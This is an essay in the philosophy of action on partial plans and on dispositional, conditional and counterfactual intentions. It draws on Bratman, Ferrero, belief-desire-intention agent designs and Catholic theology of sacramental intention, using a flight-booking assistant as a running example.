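# Partial plans, dispositional intentions and counterfactual wants: what a person intends about matters never considered

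## Intentions, wants and matters a person never considered

An intention is a state of being settled on doing something, and it guides a person's conduct and further planning. People rarely work out their intentions in full. They settle on a trip or a meal, leave most of the details for later, and never think of some of them. Can a person intend something about a matter she has never considered, and if so, what makes the intention hers? The question comes up in the philosophy of action and of language, moral theology, medicine, and lately the design of AI systems that act on people's instructions.

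In a constructed example, a woman away from home for work tells an AI assistant that can search and pay for flights to book her flight home on Sunday. She is the assistant's principal, the person it acts for. The assistant finds a direct flight for 340 euros and another for 190, the cheapest on offer. The cheaper flight leaves on Sunday afternoon, stops overnight at a connecting airport and lands on Monday morning. She didn't mention stops in her message, and she has never thought about overnight stops, on this trip or any other. Is avoiding an overnight stop part of what she intends?

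How she would react to an overnight stop does not settle whether she intended to avoid one when she sent the message, although many people will want to answer yes because she would surely be cross to find herself in a transit hotel. Asking her does not settle it either. If she replies that she wants no overnight stop, she may well intend to avoid one from then on, but it remains unclear whether she intended to ten minutes earlier. This matters if the assistant has already paid for the ticket or cannot reach her.

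### Wanting and intending

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) distinguishes three forms of intention. The traveller has an intention for the future when, on Thursday, she intends to fly on Sunday. She acts with an intention when she opens her laptop to write to the assistant, and she acts intentionally when she types the message. The puzzle about the overnight stop concerns intention for the future, where a person can be settled on something before taking any step towards it.

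Wanting an outcome means favouring it, but not necessarily being settled on bringing it about. Wants and intentions are alike in that the world is supposed to match them, whereas a belief is supposed to match the world. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers agree that anyone who intends to do something also wants to do it, at least in a thin motivational sense. Someone who visits a tiresome uncle out of duty may deny that she wants to go, but she is still motivated to go and lacks only enthusiasm for the visit.

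A person can want something very strongly without intending it. Suppose that on Thursday the traveller wants to fly on Sunday more than she wants anything else that weekend, but a colleague has asked her to stay for lunch on Monday and she is still thinking it over. She does not yet intend to take the Sunday flight. Michael Bratman, whose planning theory treats intentions as elements of plans, says the difference is commitment. A person who intends to fly on Sunday is disposed to stop reconsidering and to work out the means, and her intention controls what she does when the time comes. She can want both the Sunday flight and the Monday lunch without any fault in her thinking, but on Bratman's view it is a fault to intend both while knowing that she cannot do both. Some of his critics think this demand for consistency can give way to other considerations.

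Donald Davidson once held that to have an intention is to have a suitable desire and a suitable belief. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on agency, philosophers of action widely hold that no such combination amounts to an intention, although a few still pursue the reduction. Others, drawing on Elizabeth Anscombe, deny that intention is a mental state. On their account, someone who intends to fly home is already on the way to doing so, however faintly. This account has a difficulty that bears directly on the overnight stop, because people also intend to avoid things. If someone intends not to be hit by a car on her walk home, it is hard to say which action she is on the way to performing. The more orthodox view, that an intention is a mental state, at least leaves room for an intention to avoid something.

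The traveller may well want to avoid a night in transit, and that want counts against the cheap ticket. But it might be outweighed by a saving of 150 euros, so an assistant that knew only her wants could fairly weigh the bad night against the fare. If she intends to avoid an overnight stop, the assistant has nothing to weigh, because the cheap ticket fails to carry out that intention no matter how much it saves.

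### Intentions outside present thought

A cyclist who signals and moves out to turn left has an occurrent intention to turn left, meaning one that is active in her mind or conduct now. Philosophers commonly assume either that occurrent states are conscious states or that they are manifestations of dispositions, in the way that a glass manifests its fragility when it breaks. Bartlett (2018), in *Occurrent states*, rejects both accounts and proposes that occurrent states are active states. This activity could consist in changes in the state's neural basis or in its causal interactions with other states. If the cyclist turns out of habit while thinking about supper, her intention is not occurrent if "occurrent" means "conscious", but it is occurrent on the causal account if it is still guiding her arms.

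The same cyclist intends to visit her sister on Saturday, and she still has this intention while she is asleep. It is a dispositional, or standing, intention, which a person has even when it is not active. A mere disposition to intend is different, because it is a readiness to form an intention that the person does not yet have. Her neighbour, for example, would agree at once to lend her his ladder, but she has not asked, and he intends nothing about it. The two cases are easy to confuse because both people would promptly say yes if asked. The cyclist would be reporting an intention she already had, while the neighbour would be forming a new one. They also differ before anyone asks, since she turns down another invitation for Saturday because of the visit, whereas he could sell the ladder tomorrow without going back on any plan.

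Someone who intends to take the bus if it rains has a conditional intention. She already has the intention in dry weather, and only its content is conditional. Ferrero (2009), in *Conditional Intentions*, distinguishes this from a case in which the "if" governs whether she will acquire an intention at all. "I'll take the bus if it rains" can express a plan, or it can predict that rain would make her decide on the bus. If she has the plan, she already has to keep enough money on her travel card and cannot sensibly lend the card to her brother for the day, whereas merely making the prediction doesn't commit her to any of this. On Ferrero's account, she carries out the intention only by taking the bus in the rain, and if it doesn't rain, the intention is moot. He rejects the reading on which she intends merely to make it true that either it does not rain or she takes the bus, since fine weather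 would then satisfy her intention whatever she did.

A counterfactual intention is one that a person does not have but would have under stated conditions. For example, a man walks to the pharmacy at three and finds that it closed at noon. He never intended to go in the morning, but he would have intended to if he had known the opening hours.

Nearly everyone will grant that if the traveller had noticed the overnight stop, she would have refused it. This could be true for any of three reasons, and we can't tell which from the conditional alone. She may have a standing intention that rules such stops out, or a conditional intention to refuse one if it turns up. Or she may be disposed to form an intention she does not yet have, in which case her intention to avoid the stop is so far only counterfactual.

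The boundaries are even harder to draw if Ferrero is right that most intentions carry conditions which the person neither mentions nor thinks about. His example is Donna Elvira in Mozart's *Don Giovanni*, who means to kill Giovanni unless he returns to her. She may never have asked herself whether an insincere or brief return would be enough to save him. Ferrero holds that such a condition can still qualify her intention, as part of what he calls its deep structure, and that it would show in how she acted if the case arose and in what she answered if someone described it to her. But the neighbour with the ladder would also answer promptly. Ferrero allows that spelling out such conditions is partly self-interpretation, so Elvira's answer may help to shape the condition as well as reveal it. A rival view leaves these conditions out of the intention's content and treats them as reasons for acting,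 or as the removal of obstacles to acting.

### Three ways a detail can be missing

Besides stops, the traveller's message leaves out seats, luggage and the time of day, and the assistant has to do something about each of them. What it should do depends on why the detail is missing. *How Systems Treat Intent* (Ram, Kumaran and colleagues, 2026), a review of interactive AI systems, draws a distinction that helps here.

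Suppose she decided last week to check in a suitcase and forgot to mention it. The suitcase is an unexpressed detail, meaning that her plan includes it but her message doesn't, so the assistant has to find out what she has already decided. It can look up what she did on the outward flight, or put a guess to her. If she corrects the guess, that shows the assistant had misjudged a decision she had already made. It should not act on the guess without telling her, because it can't know whether the guess is right until somebody asks her.

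She has not settled whether to sit in row 14 or row 15, and any reasonable choice would satisfy her intention, so the row is an open detail. The assistant should pick a row, show her what it picked and let her change it. Asking her first would take up her time without uncovering anything she had already decided. People sometimes leave details open on purpose, but they also do it without thinking, as she did with the row. So never having considered something does not show that she would mind how it turned out.

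An unformed detail is one that she has not settled but is not indifferent to. If shown the options, she would accept some and reject others. Suppose the overnight stop is like this. She might take the 190-euro ticket if she had a decent hotel and a free Monday, but not if she had to spend the night on a bench. Asking which ticket she had decided on would be a mistake, because she hasn't decided. The assistant does better to show her the two tickets side by side, or to ask what she has to do on Monday and how much the saving matters to her. She forms her view as she answers, so her reply is a new decision, perhaps a tentative one. A question about the suitcase may look the same on the screen, but her reply to it gives the assistant a decision that already existed.

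A wider decision may already settle whether the traveller would stop overnight, even though she never considered it. If she resolved years ago to sleep at home before every working day, and Monday is one, the matter is settled and she has just not expressed it. Another traveller, who sleeps well anywhere and has nothing to do on Monday, may not care, so for her the question is open. All of these travellers would send the same message.

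Mistaking one kind of gap for another causes its own problems. If an assistant treats an unformed detail as open, it buys the cheap ticket and commits her to a night she might have refused. If it treats the detail as unexpressed, it asks her to confirm a decision she has not made, and a busy person may simply say yes. An assistant that treats open details as unformed consults her about the row, the meal and the boarding group, until she would have done better to book the flight herself.

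### What could make it her intention

Several kinds of fact might make avoiding an overnight stop part of what the traveller intends. On one view, she intends it only if she once considered such stops and decided against them, which she never did. The fact might instead be what her existing plan requires or excludes. If she is settled on opening a meeting at nine on Monday, a flight that lands at ten does not fit, whether or not she has noticed. She might also have a general dispositional intention that covers the case, such as a resolution to sleep at home before working days. The fact could also lie in a background she shares with other people about what a flight home normally involves, or in her disposition to act and react in certain ways, without any intention that mentions stops. It could be the counterfactual fact that she would have ruled the stop out had she considered it. Or there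 may be no fact until somebody asks her, in which case an assistant that books the cheap ticket neither carries out nor goes against an intention of hers about overnight stops.

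## A flight home planned only in part: how intentions leave details open

A plan can settle that someone will fly home and leave almost everything else about the journey for later. Bratman gives an example in *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992). He is staying at a hotel and intends to fly back to San Francisco on Sunday evening. He plans to meet an old friend that afternoon but has not decided how to get to the airport. He could take an afternoon limousine, a cab or a bus. The example illustrates the planning theory that Bratman (1987) had already set out at book length.

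He intends to fly and knows he can't do so without getting to the airport. If he keeps that intention but never settles on a way of getting there, his plan has a fault that Bratman calls means-end incoherence. A plan avoids this fault if its sub-plans about means and preliminary steps are at least as extensive as the person believes the plan requires at that time. On Thursday he need not have decided anything about the airport, but by six on Sunday he should have. If he learned that the bus company stops selling tickets on Saturday, he would have to think about the bus sooner.

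The limousine would solve the problem, but he can't ride in it and also sit with his friend. Since he is settled on seeing the friend, the limousine is ruled out before he compares any prices. Bratman describes prior intentions as a filter of admissibility on options. The filter rests on a demand for consistency, which Bratman (1984), in *Two Faces of Intention*, explains roughly as the requirement that it should be possible for a person to carry out her whole plan in a world where her beliefs are true. The limousine would fail this test even if it were the cheapest and most comfortable way to travel.

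Taking a cab and taking a bus are both compatible with his earlier intentions, provided he does so after seeing his friend. He therefore compares them, weighing speed and convenience against cost. His wants decide which he takes, but only among the options his earlier intentions leave open. If he settles on a cab at six, noticing that it is six will normally be enough to make him try to take one.

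Bratman plans in stages rather than leaving everything until Sunday evening or settling everything on Thursday. He argues against waiting because deliberation takes time and other resources. A person who left every question to the moment of action would still be working out at the hotel door whether to fly, whom to see first and what to ride in. People also need to coordinate with others and with themselves at other times. Bratman's spouse plans to meet him when he lands, which she can do only because he has settled on a flight, but she doesn't need to know whether he took the bus.

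The case against settling everything on Thursday comes from *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (1988), which Bratman wrote with two AI researchers, Israel and Pollack. They point out that agents are short of knowledge as well as time. The world may change in ways agents can't anticipate, so a highly detailed plan for the far future is often not worth the trouble. The parts a person does settle have to stay fairly stable, even when new information comes in, or they would be no help in planning the rest. So Bratman's intention to fly on Sunday is complete as an intention, although the plan it belongs to is partial.

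### Counting the ways to finish the plan

Some invented figures help show what such a plan settles. Suppose Bratman will be with his friend from two until five and must reach the airport by eight. The limousine leaves only at three. A cab takes forty minutes and the bus ninety. If we ignore these constraints, he could leave at three, six or seven, in any of the three vehicles, and pay by card or in cash. That gives 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 ways of completing the plan, two for each cell of this table.

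| | Leave at three | Leave at six | Leave at seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limousine | Misses the friend | Does not run | Does not run |
| Cab | Misses the friend | Works | Works |
| Bus | Misses the friend | Works | Arrives at half past eight |

Six of the eighteen clash with the meeting, four need a limousine that doesn't exist, and two get him to the airport too late. In all six that remain, he leaves the hotel after five and doesn't take the limousine, so his plans and beliefs together require both. They leave open whether he takes a cab or a bus and whether he pays by card or in cash. But if he takes the bus, he must leave at six. His plans and beliefs exclude the seven o'clock bus even though he may know the timetable and the time of his flight without ever having put the two together.

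A plan can therefore rule out an option that the person has never considered. For example, the earlier traveller's nine o'clock meeting rules out a flight that lands at ten.

It is less clear that she thereby intends to avoid the stop. Her plan conflicts with the late flight, but she could resolve the conflict by moving the meeting. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bratman has come to accept that norms of this kind have "wide scope", meaning they forbid a combination of attitudes without specifying which one to give up. On that reading, someone who works out that the ten o'clock landing is impossible has learned that she must give something up. She hasn't discovered an intention she already had, although she may well form a new one on the spot.

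Beliefs matter too. If Bratman thinks the bus takes forty minutes, then leaving at seven by bus is consistent with everything he intends and believes, so he could rationally plan on it, and he would miss his plane. A hotel clerk who knows the real timetable should warn him that the bus would defeat his aim of catching the plane, but the clerk would be wrong to say that he had already ruled out the seven o'clock bus.

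Counting completions also doesn't separate open details from unformed ones. Vehicle and method of payment both vary among the six completions. But suppose he doesn't care how he pays, while he would want to look at the fares before choosing between cab and bus. Then payment is an open detail and the vehicle is an unformed one. His plan leaves both unsettled, and only his wants show the difference. Similarly, if the traveller has nothing on Monday, the overnight stop passes the filter, and she has reasons for and against it but, as far as this plan goes, no intention about it.

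### Intending one or the other

Until he chooses, Bratman can truthfully say that he intends to take a cab or a bus. It doesn't follow that he intends to take a cab, nor that he intends to take a bus.

The philosopher W. V. Quine drew attention to a similar gap in talk about wanting. A man says that he wants a sloop, which is a kind of sailing boat. He may have a particular boat in mind. Or he may simply be tired of having no sloop, in which case any sloop would do and there is none of which one can say "that is the one he wants". The two readings differ in where the word "some" belongs:

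- There is some sloop x such that he wants to own x.
- He wants this to be so: there is some sloop x that he owns.

A person can want some sloop or other without wanting any particular sloop. "Or" behaves in the same way. If only two sloops are for sale, wanting some sloop or other amounts to wanting this one or that one, and a person can want that without wanting either one in particular. The same is true of intending. When Bratman decides to take a cab, he need not intend to take any particular cab.

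Ferrero (2016), in *Pro-Tempore Disjunctive Intentions*, describes a case in which a person who intends A-or-B needs no further intention. Someone approaches him with two cookies on a tray. He wants only one and doesn't mind which. If intending to take one or the other entailed intending to take a particular one, something would have to determine which, and because he is indifferent, nothing does. He can't reasonably intend to take both, since he wants only one. The intention still guides him to within reach of the tray and, once he is there, steers him away from going without a cookie. Whatever then moves his hand towards one of them is enough to carry out the intention.

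Bratman argues for a similar conclusion with an example about two video games. An ambidextrous player plays both at once, trying to hit a target in each. He knows the games are linked so that he can't hit both targets, but each is hard to hit and there is a reward for hitting either, so it makes sense to try for both. If he intended to hit the first target, then by symmetry he would also intend to hit the second. He would then have two intentions that he knows he can't jointly carry out, which would be irrational, and he is not being irrational. So Bratman concludes that he intends neither. This argument depends on the demand that a person's intentions be consistent. One reply, which the Stanford Encyclopedia reports, is that the player does intend to hit each target and that cases like this are exceptions to the demand. The cookie case is better evidence because the person in it isn't even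 trying for both.

People also say "A or B" when they care a great deal which it is. Ferrero has settled on going either to a conference in Italy or to a festival in Austria, which take place at the same time, but he can't yet tell which would be better. He calls his intention pro-tempore disjunctive, meaning that he pursues both trips until he judges one to be better or can no longer pursue both. If he still has no view by then, he will just pick one. Keeping both possible may require extra work, such as making a second set of arrangements. With the cookies, he had no reason to keep both available, and if somebody offered him one early, he could take it and forget the other.

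Bratman's "cab or bus" might be like the cookies or like the two trips. If it is like the trips, he should carry change for the bus and keep the number of a cab firm. Or he might just have left the question for later, without intending to keep both options open. He could say "I'll take a cab or a bus" in any of these cases.

Philosophers use "partial intention" to mean something quite different from a partial plan. Richard Holton's *Partial Belief, Partial Intention* (2008) proposes that a partial intention relates to an ordinary, all-out intention much as a partial belief relates to an all-out belief. His example is a man with overdue library books. He could return them on the way home, but he is likely to forget and cycle past. He could renew them online, but the password is at home and he would need his laptop. So he packs both the books and the laptop. On Holton's definition, as quoted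 in Archer's *Do We Need Partial Intentions?*, an intention is partial if it is designed to achieve some end and comes with one or more alternative intentions designed to achieve the same end. The man may have planned his whole route to the library and still have only a partial intention to return the books. Bratman all-out intends to fly home and has no other way of getting there in reserve, but his plan is incomplete.

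Holton needs the notion of partial intentions because two all-out intentions would conflict, whereas partial intentions, like partial beliefs, need not be jointly achievable. Archer doubts that this amounts to an account and thinks intentions to try are enough. He also rejects the idea that the man intends to return the books and intends to renew them if he fails. He argues that "if I don't return them, I renew them" is logically equivalent to "I return them or I renew them", so the man would satisfy the conditional intention by returning them and would have no reason to pack the laptop. But this argument relies on the either-or reading of conditional intentions that Ferrero rejects, and a man who has the back-up plan has to bring the laptop. So the conditional analysis may survive Archer's objection. Ferrero himself thinks partial intentions are unnecessary because all-out intentions with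 complex contents are enough.

### Policies and an evening without work

Some intentions cover more than one occasion. Bratman (2005), in *Personal Rules and Rational Willpower*, describes a person who likes wine with dinner and likes to work afterwards, but finds that a second glass spoils the work. She can adopt a policy of having only one glass at dinner. Bratman treats a policy as a general intention. Hers organises what she does over months, while deciding at the table to have a second glass just this once would be a singular commitment about that evening.

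Because the policy is general, it covers dinners she could not have pictured when she adopted it. Suppose her train breaks down and a family in a village she has never heard of gives her supper and a glass of the local red. She has work to finish that night. Although she never considered this dinner, she already intends to stop at one glass. When her host lifts the bottle again, she only has to notice that this is a dinner and that she has had her glass. The intention is hers because she actually made a decision about dinners in general.

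Now suppose it is the last night of her holiday and she has no work to do until the following week. Does she already intend to refuse the second glass? Her policy of "one glass at dinner" covers the evening, but her reason for adopting it doesn't apply. Perhaps she meant the policy to hold at every dinner because she doesn't trust herself with exceptions. Or it may have carried an unspoken condition, of the kind Ferrero finds in most intentions, that she means to work afterwards. Or perhaps she was thinking only of working evenings when she adopted the policy, and nothing in her mind settled which other evenings it covered.

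Her past conduct may help decide between these. If she has often had two glasses on holiday with no sense of breaking a rule, the condition was probably part of the policy. If on such evenings she says "just this once", she is treating the second glass as an exception to a policy that applies. But on her first holiday since adopting the policy, there may be no evidence of either kind, and there may be no fact for evidence to reveal. When she answers her host, she may be deciding how far the policy goes, which would make it more definite.

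Bratman's account of when to stick to a policy doesn't settle whether she departs from an intention when she drinks a second glass of wine on the last night of the holiday. He thinks there is a presumption in favour of following a policy, which a present preference for something else normally overrides, but that the preference may lose its force if the person expects to regret acting on it. She expects no regret that night, so the second glass is reasonable whether or not the policy applies.

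A policy is also more than a steady pattern of behaviour. Someone who never wants a second glass will refuse it as reliably as someone with a policy of refusing, but without any such intention. A comment from the 2020 Collective Intentionality Conference explains why some dispositions cannot come from a further intention. Anyone who intends to sell a car is disposed to take whatever steps turn out to be necessary. If that disposition had to come from a further intention to take those steps, that intention would need its own disposition, which would need another intention, and so on without end. At some point a person must simply be disposed to go on in a certain way. So even if someone would reliably do something next, that alone is not evidence of a further intention.

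### Designs and logics for artificial agents

Bratman, Israel and Pollack wanted to specify an artificial agent that could reason about means and weigh alternatives before its circumstances changed. Their belief-desire-intention architecture represents the agent's beliefs, desires and intentions separately. The intentions belong to plans the agent has adopted. A separate library holds recipes, which are ways of doing things that the agent knows about but may not have adopted.

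One component proposes ways to fill in each partial plan, and another proposes options when the surroundings change. A compatibility filter then checks every proposal against the plans the agent has already adopted. Deliberation weighs the compatible options and adds the chosen one to those plans. The filter has to take much less computation than deliberation, or there would be no point in having it.

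Many earlier planning programs used partial plans, but only as a stage on the way to a complete one. Bratman and colleagues suggested that an agent should act on plans that are still partial. In their example, a woman decides to pick up a book at the bookstore but leaves open her route and which credit card to use. If she also plans to spend all her cash at lunch, she can still buy the book, but she couldn't if she had decided to pay in cash. Leaving the method of payment open therefore saves thought and also gives her plan fewer ways to clash with her other intentions.

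The design also needs a way for an agent to reopen a plan. For example, a robot called Rosie goes to mend a computer display, planning to replace the tube, and arrives to find that somebody has turned the contrast down. Turning the contrast up is incompatible with the plan to fix the display by replacing the tube, so the filter would reject it. A second mechanism, the filter override, lets the robot consider this option anyway because it may be much cheaper. The designer must tune the override so that the robot reconsiders often enough but not all the time.

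An agent built this way does not have to store anything corresponding to "do not take the limousine". When somebody proposes the limousine, the agent checks it against the meeting with the friend and rejects it. It could also reject an option that neither it nor its designer had represented before. However, Bratman and colleagues allow that a filter that uses little computation may be "leaky" and let through options that are incompatible with the agent's plans, or "clogged" and block some that are compatible. An agent's reaction to a new option is therefore fallible evidence of what its plans exclude, and there is no reason to think that people's reactions are more reliable.

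The computer scientists Cohen and Levesque developed the theory more mathematically. *Persistence, Intention, and Commitment* (1990) builds a logic of beliefs, goals, actions and intentions, partly as a specification for artificial agents. *Intention is choice with commitment*, also from 1990, emphasizes the conditions under which an agent may drop a goal. The central notion is a persistent goal. An agent has a persistent goal that p if it believes that p is not yet true, has chosen that p be true later, and will not give up this choice until it believes that p has come about or never will. A further version also lets the agent drop the goal when its reason for having it lapses. An intention is a persistent goal of having done something.

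The logic represents an agent's choice as a set of possible worlds, each a complete way things might go. Something is a goal if it holds in every world in the set. Suppose Bratman's set contains exactly the six completions from the table. He takes a cab or a bus in all six, so taking a cab or a bus is a goal. He takes no cab in some of them and no bus in others, so neither is a goal by itself.

The persistence condition also helps separate what an agent intends from what it only foresees. Imagine that Bratman expects to miss a concert at the hotel on Sunday because he is flying home. He foresees missing it but doesn't seem to intend to. On Cohen and Levesque's approach, an agent need not intend all the side effects it foresees. If the organisers moved the concert to Monday in San Francisco, Bratman would not look for another way to miss it. He was never committed to missing it, even though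 on Thursday this was true in every future that he had chosen and thought possible. The same test suggests that he doesn't intend to avoid the limousine, since he might happily take it if the friend cancelled.

Possible worlds alone, however, cannot distinguish a detail that a person has left open from one the person has never considered, because every world settles every detail. In each of the six worlds, Bratman pays by card or in cash. The set of worlds is the same whether he thought about payment on Thursday and left it open or never thought about it. So the logic can represent what a plan leaves unsettled, but it would need something more to represent whether the person had considered it.

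### Whether a plan must be filled in over time

Most philosophers who follow Bratman assume that a person with a partial plan is under some pressure to complete it as time passes. Brian Hedden, in *Reasons Without Persons*, denies that a theory of rationality needs any norms about reasoning over time. *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality* distinguishes synchronic requirements, which concern how things ought to be at a time, from diachronic ones, which concern how they ought to be across time. It calls a requirement irreducibly diachronic if someone can violate it without violating any synchronic requirement. Hedden holds that there are no fundamental requirements of that sort. Snedegar (2017), in *Time-slice rationality and filling in plans*, replies that there is at least one, a norm to fill in the details of one's coarse-grained plans.

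A constructed version of the airport case illustrates the disagreement. Bratman intends to fly and keeps putting off the question of the cab. At five, and again at six, he has plenty of time and knows it. He then gets absorbed in a newspaper, and when he looks up it is a quarter to eight. He sees that he can't reach the airport in time, so he gives up his intention to fly. His intentions fit his beliefs at every moment, since he intends to fly only while he believes he still has time. Yet he seems to have gone wrong. If he has, and if no single moment contains the fault, he seems to have violated a norm about what to do over a stretch of time.

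A defender of Hedden can look for a moment when the traveller was at fault. Perhaps at six he should already have intended to watch the clock, because he knew he tends to get lost in newspapers. Or he may have made a practical mistake, like forgetting an umbrella, without being irrational. Snedegar also explores a synchronic approach to filling in plans, so his reply leaves that option open. The example does seem to favour a diachronic norm, but only if we are already confident that reading the newspaper was irrational as well as unlucky.

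Either way, the norm would require him to settle on some means of reaching the airport, but not on any particular one. Even if he is at fault for having no intention about the transfer, it doesn't follow that he secretly intended to take the cab.

Joseph Raz and Niko Kolodny, among others, have challenged the planning norms more radically, arguing that intentions face no special demands of consistency and coherence, only the ordinary reasons for doing one thing or another. On this view, Bratman would have good reason to see his friend and good reason to fly, but having plans that clash would not be a further mistake. Bratman (2017), in *Rational Planning Agency*, answers that the usefulness of planning does not fully explain why the norms bind in a particular case. He adds that they track conditions of self-governance, in which a person directs her own life at a time and over time. If the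 sceptics are right, timetables can still make a plan impossible to carry out together with the late flight or the limousine, but that impossibility would put no special pressure of its own on the person who has the plan.

### Intending as already being under way

All of this takes an intention to be a state of mind with a certain role in planning. Michael Thompson develops a rival view, drawn from Anscombe, that someone who intends to fly home is already in the process of doing so. His supporters point out that in ordinary English one can say on Monday that a friend "is visiting the zoo next Thursday" even if he hasn't done anything about it yet.

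Their better argument, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets it out, starts from how people explain actions. If someone asks why a man is calling a cab, we can answer "because he's flying home" or "because he intends to fly home", and the two explanations seem to belong together. If intending to do something is already being under way in doing it, they belong together because both refer to an action in progress. Those who hold that intentions are mental states must also explain the connection, but the argument doesn't show that they can't.

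Thompson's view handles some open details easily. A man walking home usually hasn't settled which side of the street he will be on when he passes the bakery, but he is still walking home. Bratman's choice between cab and bus is similar, because each is a way of going to the airport, which is part of the journey he has begun. We don't need to posit a separate action of taking-a-cab-or-a-bus.

Other cases are harder. Someone may intend to have a drink with dinner or a dessert afterwards, but not both, and it is difficult to name the one action she is on the way to performing. Someone else may intend to blink at three tomorrow afternoon, which requires no preparation. A third person intends to walk home by the shortest route but has taken a wrong turning, so he can no longer do what he intends. If he is still "on the way" to doing it, the phrase covers progress towards something now impossible,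 and it is natural to explain what he is aiming at by the intention in his mind.

The limousine example is a reminder that this view has trouble with intentions to avoid something. Thompson could reply that Bratman doesn't need a separate intention about the limousine, because turning it down is just part of how he goes about meeting his friend. That seems right for Bratman, who has no objection to limousines, but it would be less convincing for someone who had resolved never to ride in one.

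## A distracted priest and an unconscious convert: intentions without present thought

Catholic theologians had a practical reason to ask what people intend when their minds are not on what they are doing. The Church teaches that a sacrament, a rite such as baptism that Catholics believe confers grace, takes effect only if the minister who performs it intends at least to do what the Church does, as the Council of Trent stated in 1547. But priests' minds wander, and some recipients are unconscious, so theologians had to say what counts as intending something without thinking about it.

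They took their reason for requiring an intention from Thomas Aquinas. People pour water on each other to wash, to heal and in play, and the movements may be the same each time. Something else has to make a pouring a baptism, and Aquinas held that it is the minister's intention.

### Four grades of intention

Delany (1910), in the Catholic Encyclopedia's *Intention*, sorts intentions into four grades. The first is actual intention. A priest baptising a baby with his mind on the rite has an actual intention, because he is willing the baptism now and is aware of doing so.

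The following Sunday he walks to the font to baptise another baby, begins the rite, and is soon thinking about a leak in the roof while he pours the water and says the words. His intention is now virtual, from the Latin *virtus*, or power, because the decision he made on the way to the font still produces his actions. Delany's example is a man who decides to go on a journey and spends it absorbed in other thoughts. The traveller intends to reach his destination all the while. In Delany's view he lacks attention, especially to his own purpose, but not will.

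Suppose a man asks for baptism in March and the priest sets a date after Easter. Before then, a car hits the man and he loses consciousness. He has a habitual intention, meaning one that he formed and has never taken back. Delany writes that there is no positive trace of such an intention continuing, and that the most one can say is that the man has not retracted it. J. M. Hervé's manual of dogmatic theology, part of which Mirus translates in *On the Intention Required in the Minister of the Sacraments*, gives the case of someone drunk or hypnotised. For example, a priest might decide at noon to baptise somebody at six, but by six he is drunk and the decision has no influence on what he does.

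The last case is a woman who never thought about baptism and is now unconscious too. Her friends are sure that she would have asked for it if anyone had explained it to her. Theologians call hers an interpretative intention, but both Delany and Hervé doubt that she has any intention. Delany says such an intention has "never been really elicited", which in scholastic usage means that the will has never produced it. Other people merely assume that she would have had this purpose if she had considered the matter. Unlike the priest and the convert, she never did anything that began an intention.

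Thomas Aquinas and Hervé agree that a distracted priest's intention is enough, but they use the word "habitual" differently. In the *Summa Theologica*, Aquinas says that a minister who is thinking of something else has a habitual intention and that this is enough. Hervé says that a habitual intention is not enough, but explains that the older scholastics used "habitual" for what later writers called "virtual". He also records a looser use, in which "habitual intention" means an ease of acting that comes from repetition. A priest with a diseased mind might climb to the altar and begin Mass in this way without having decided to.

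### What a minister needs and what a recipient needs

A virtual intention is enough for the minister. Delany thinks an actual one would often be practically impossible, and Hervé agrees that nobody can keep his mind from wandering. A habitual or interpretative intention is not enough because, according to Delany, neither exists while the priest confers the sacrament, so neither can determine what he does. The drunk priest may pour the water correctly, but his decision at noon does not make this a baptism.

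Recipients need less, and children below the age of reason need no intention at all. Adults need some, because the Church holds that God does not justify them without their cooperation. Delany admits that it is not always clear how much, but his rule is that the more the recipient's own acts go into making the sacrament, the more intention is required. Penance and marriage ordinarily call for a virtual intention. A habitual one is enough for the other sacraments, including baptism, so the priest can baptise the unconscious convert.

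How much intention a person needs seems to depend on what the intention is for. Delany denies that a habitual intention exists at the moment of the rite, yet accepts one from the convert. The different roles of minister and convert help to explain this. A minister's intention has to shape an action while he performs it, and a decision that no longer influences him cannot do that. The convert only agrees to what someone else does to him, and his agreement can stand after he has stopped thinking about it, as a signature does. Delany notes that paying a debt requires no intention at all, since it is enough that the creditor gets his money.

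For a dying person who is unconscious, Delany goes further and allows the habitual intention to be implicit. The person may have formed a general purpose of using the Church's help at the end and never withdrawn it. A sailor might resolve at twenty to die with the sacraments, then fall off a ladder at seventy. He never pictured the ladder, or a priest anointing him in a hospital corridor, but his resolution covers both, much as a policy of drinking one glass of wine at dinner covers a dinner the drinker could not have foreseen.

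The sailor's resolution is distinct from an interpretative intention, though a sceptic might say that accepting the first lets the second back in, because the same evidence suggests both. The priest in the corridor has probably never heard of the resolution. He infers it from a rosary in a coat pocket, or from what a daughter says, and this would also suggest that the sailor would have asked for a priest. But a man might carry his mother's rosary for fifty years without resolving anything, and still have asked for a priest if he had known he was about to die. Delany names no sacrament for which this man's interpretative intention would be enough.

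Hervé's manual also considers things that the minister has overlooked. A priest at Mass believes he has ten hosts (the wafers he is to consecrate) in front of him, but an eleventh is stuck underneath. Hervé says we may presume that a minister directs his intention to whatever is present, so a mistake about the number does no harm unless he has actually restricted his intention to a definite number. The priest therefore consecrates a host he doesn't know is there. If he instead sees all eleven and means to consecrate only ten, without settling which, the *Roman Missal* treats the consecration as ineffectual. The man who was content with either of two cookies could leave the choice open because he would eventually take one, but nothing later in the Mass will pick out the ten hosts.

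Conditions raise a related problem. "If you are alive, I baptise you" can be valid, because the person is already alive or dead when the priest speaks. "I absolve you, if the sun rises tomorrow" is invalid if the priest really makes his intention depend on the sunrise. Hervé argues that the priest lacks the intention when he says the words, and that he has finished speaking by the time the sun rises. On Ferrero's account of conditional intentions, the priest could already have the intention as he speaks. But the theologians might still be right that the absolution is invalid, because such an intention might not be able to make his present words an absolution.

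### Activity without awareness

The four grades correspond only roughly to the modern terms.

| Grade | Case | Enough for the minister? | Enough for an adult recipient? | Nearest modern term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | Attentive priest | Yes | Yes | Occurrent |
| Virtual | Distracted priest | Yes | Yes | Occurrent or dispositional, depending on the account |
| Habitual | Unconscious convert | No | For most sacraments | Dispositional, with exceptions |
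| Interpretative | Woman who never considered baptism | No | Delany names no case | Counterfactual |

If an occurrent intention has to be conscious, the distracted priest and the convert both have only dispositional intentions, as does the cyclist who turns out of habit. But the theologians drew their most important line for ministers between the priest's grade of intention and the convert's. They had a good reason, since the priest's intention is keeping his hands and voice going, while the convert's isn't sustaining any action. The priest is therefore a good case for Bartlett's claim that "occurrent" does not mean "conscious".

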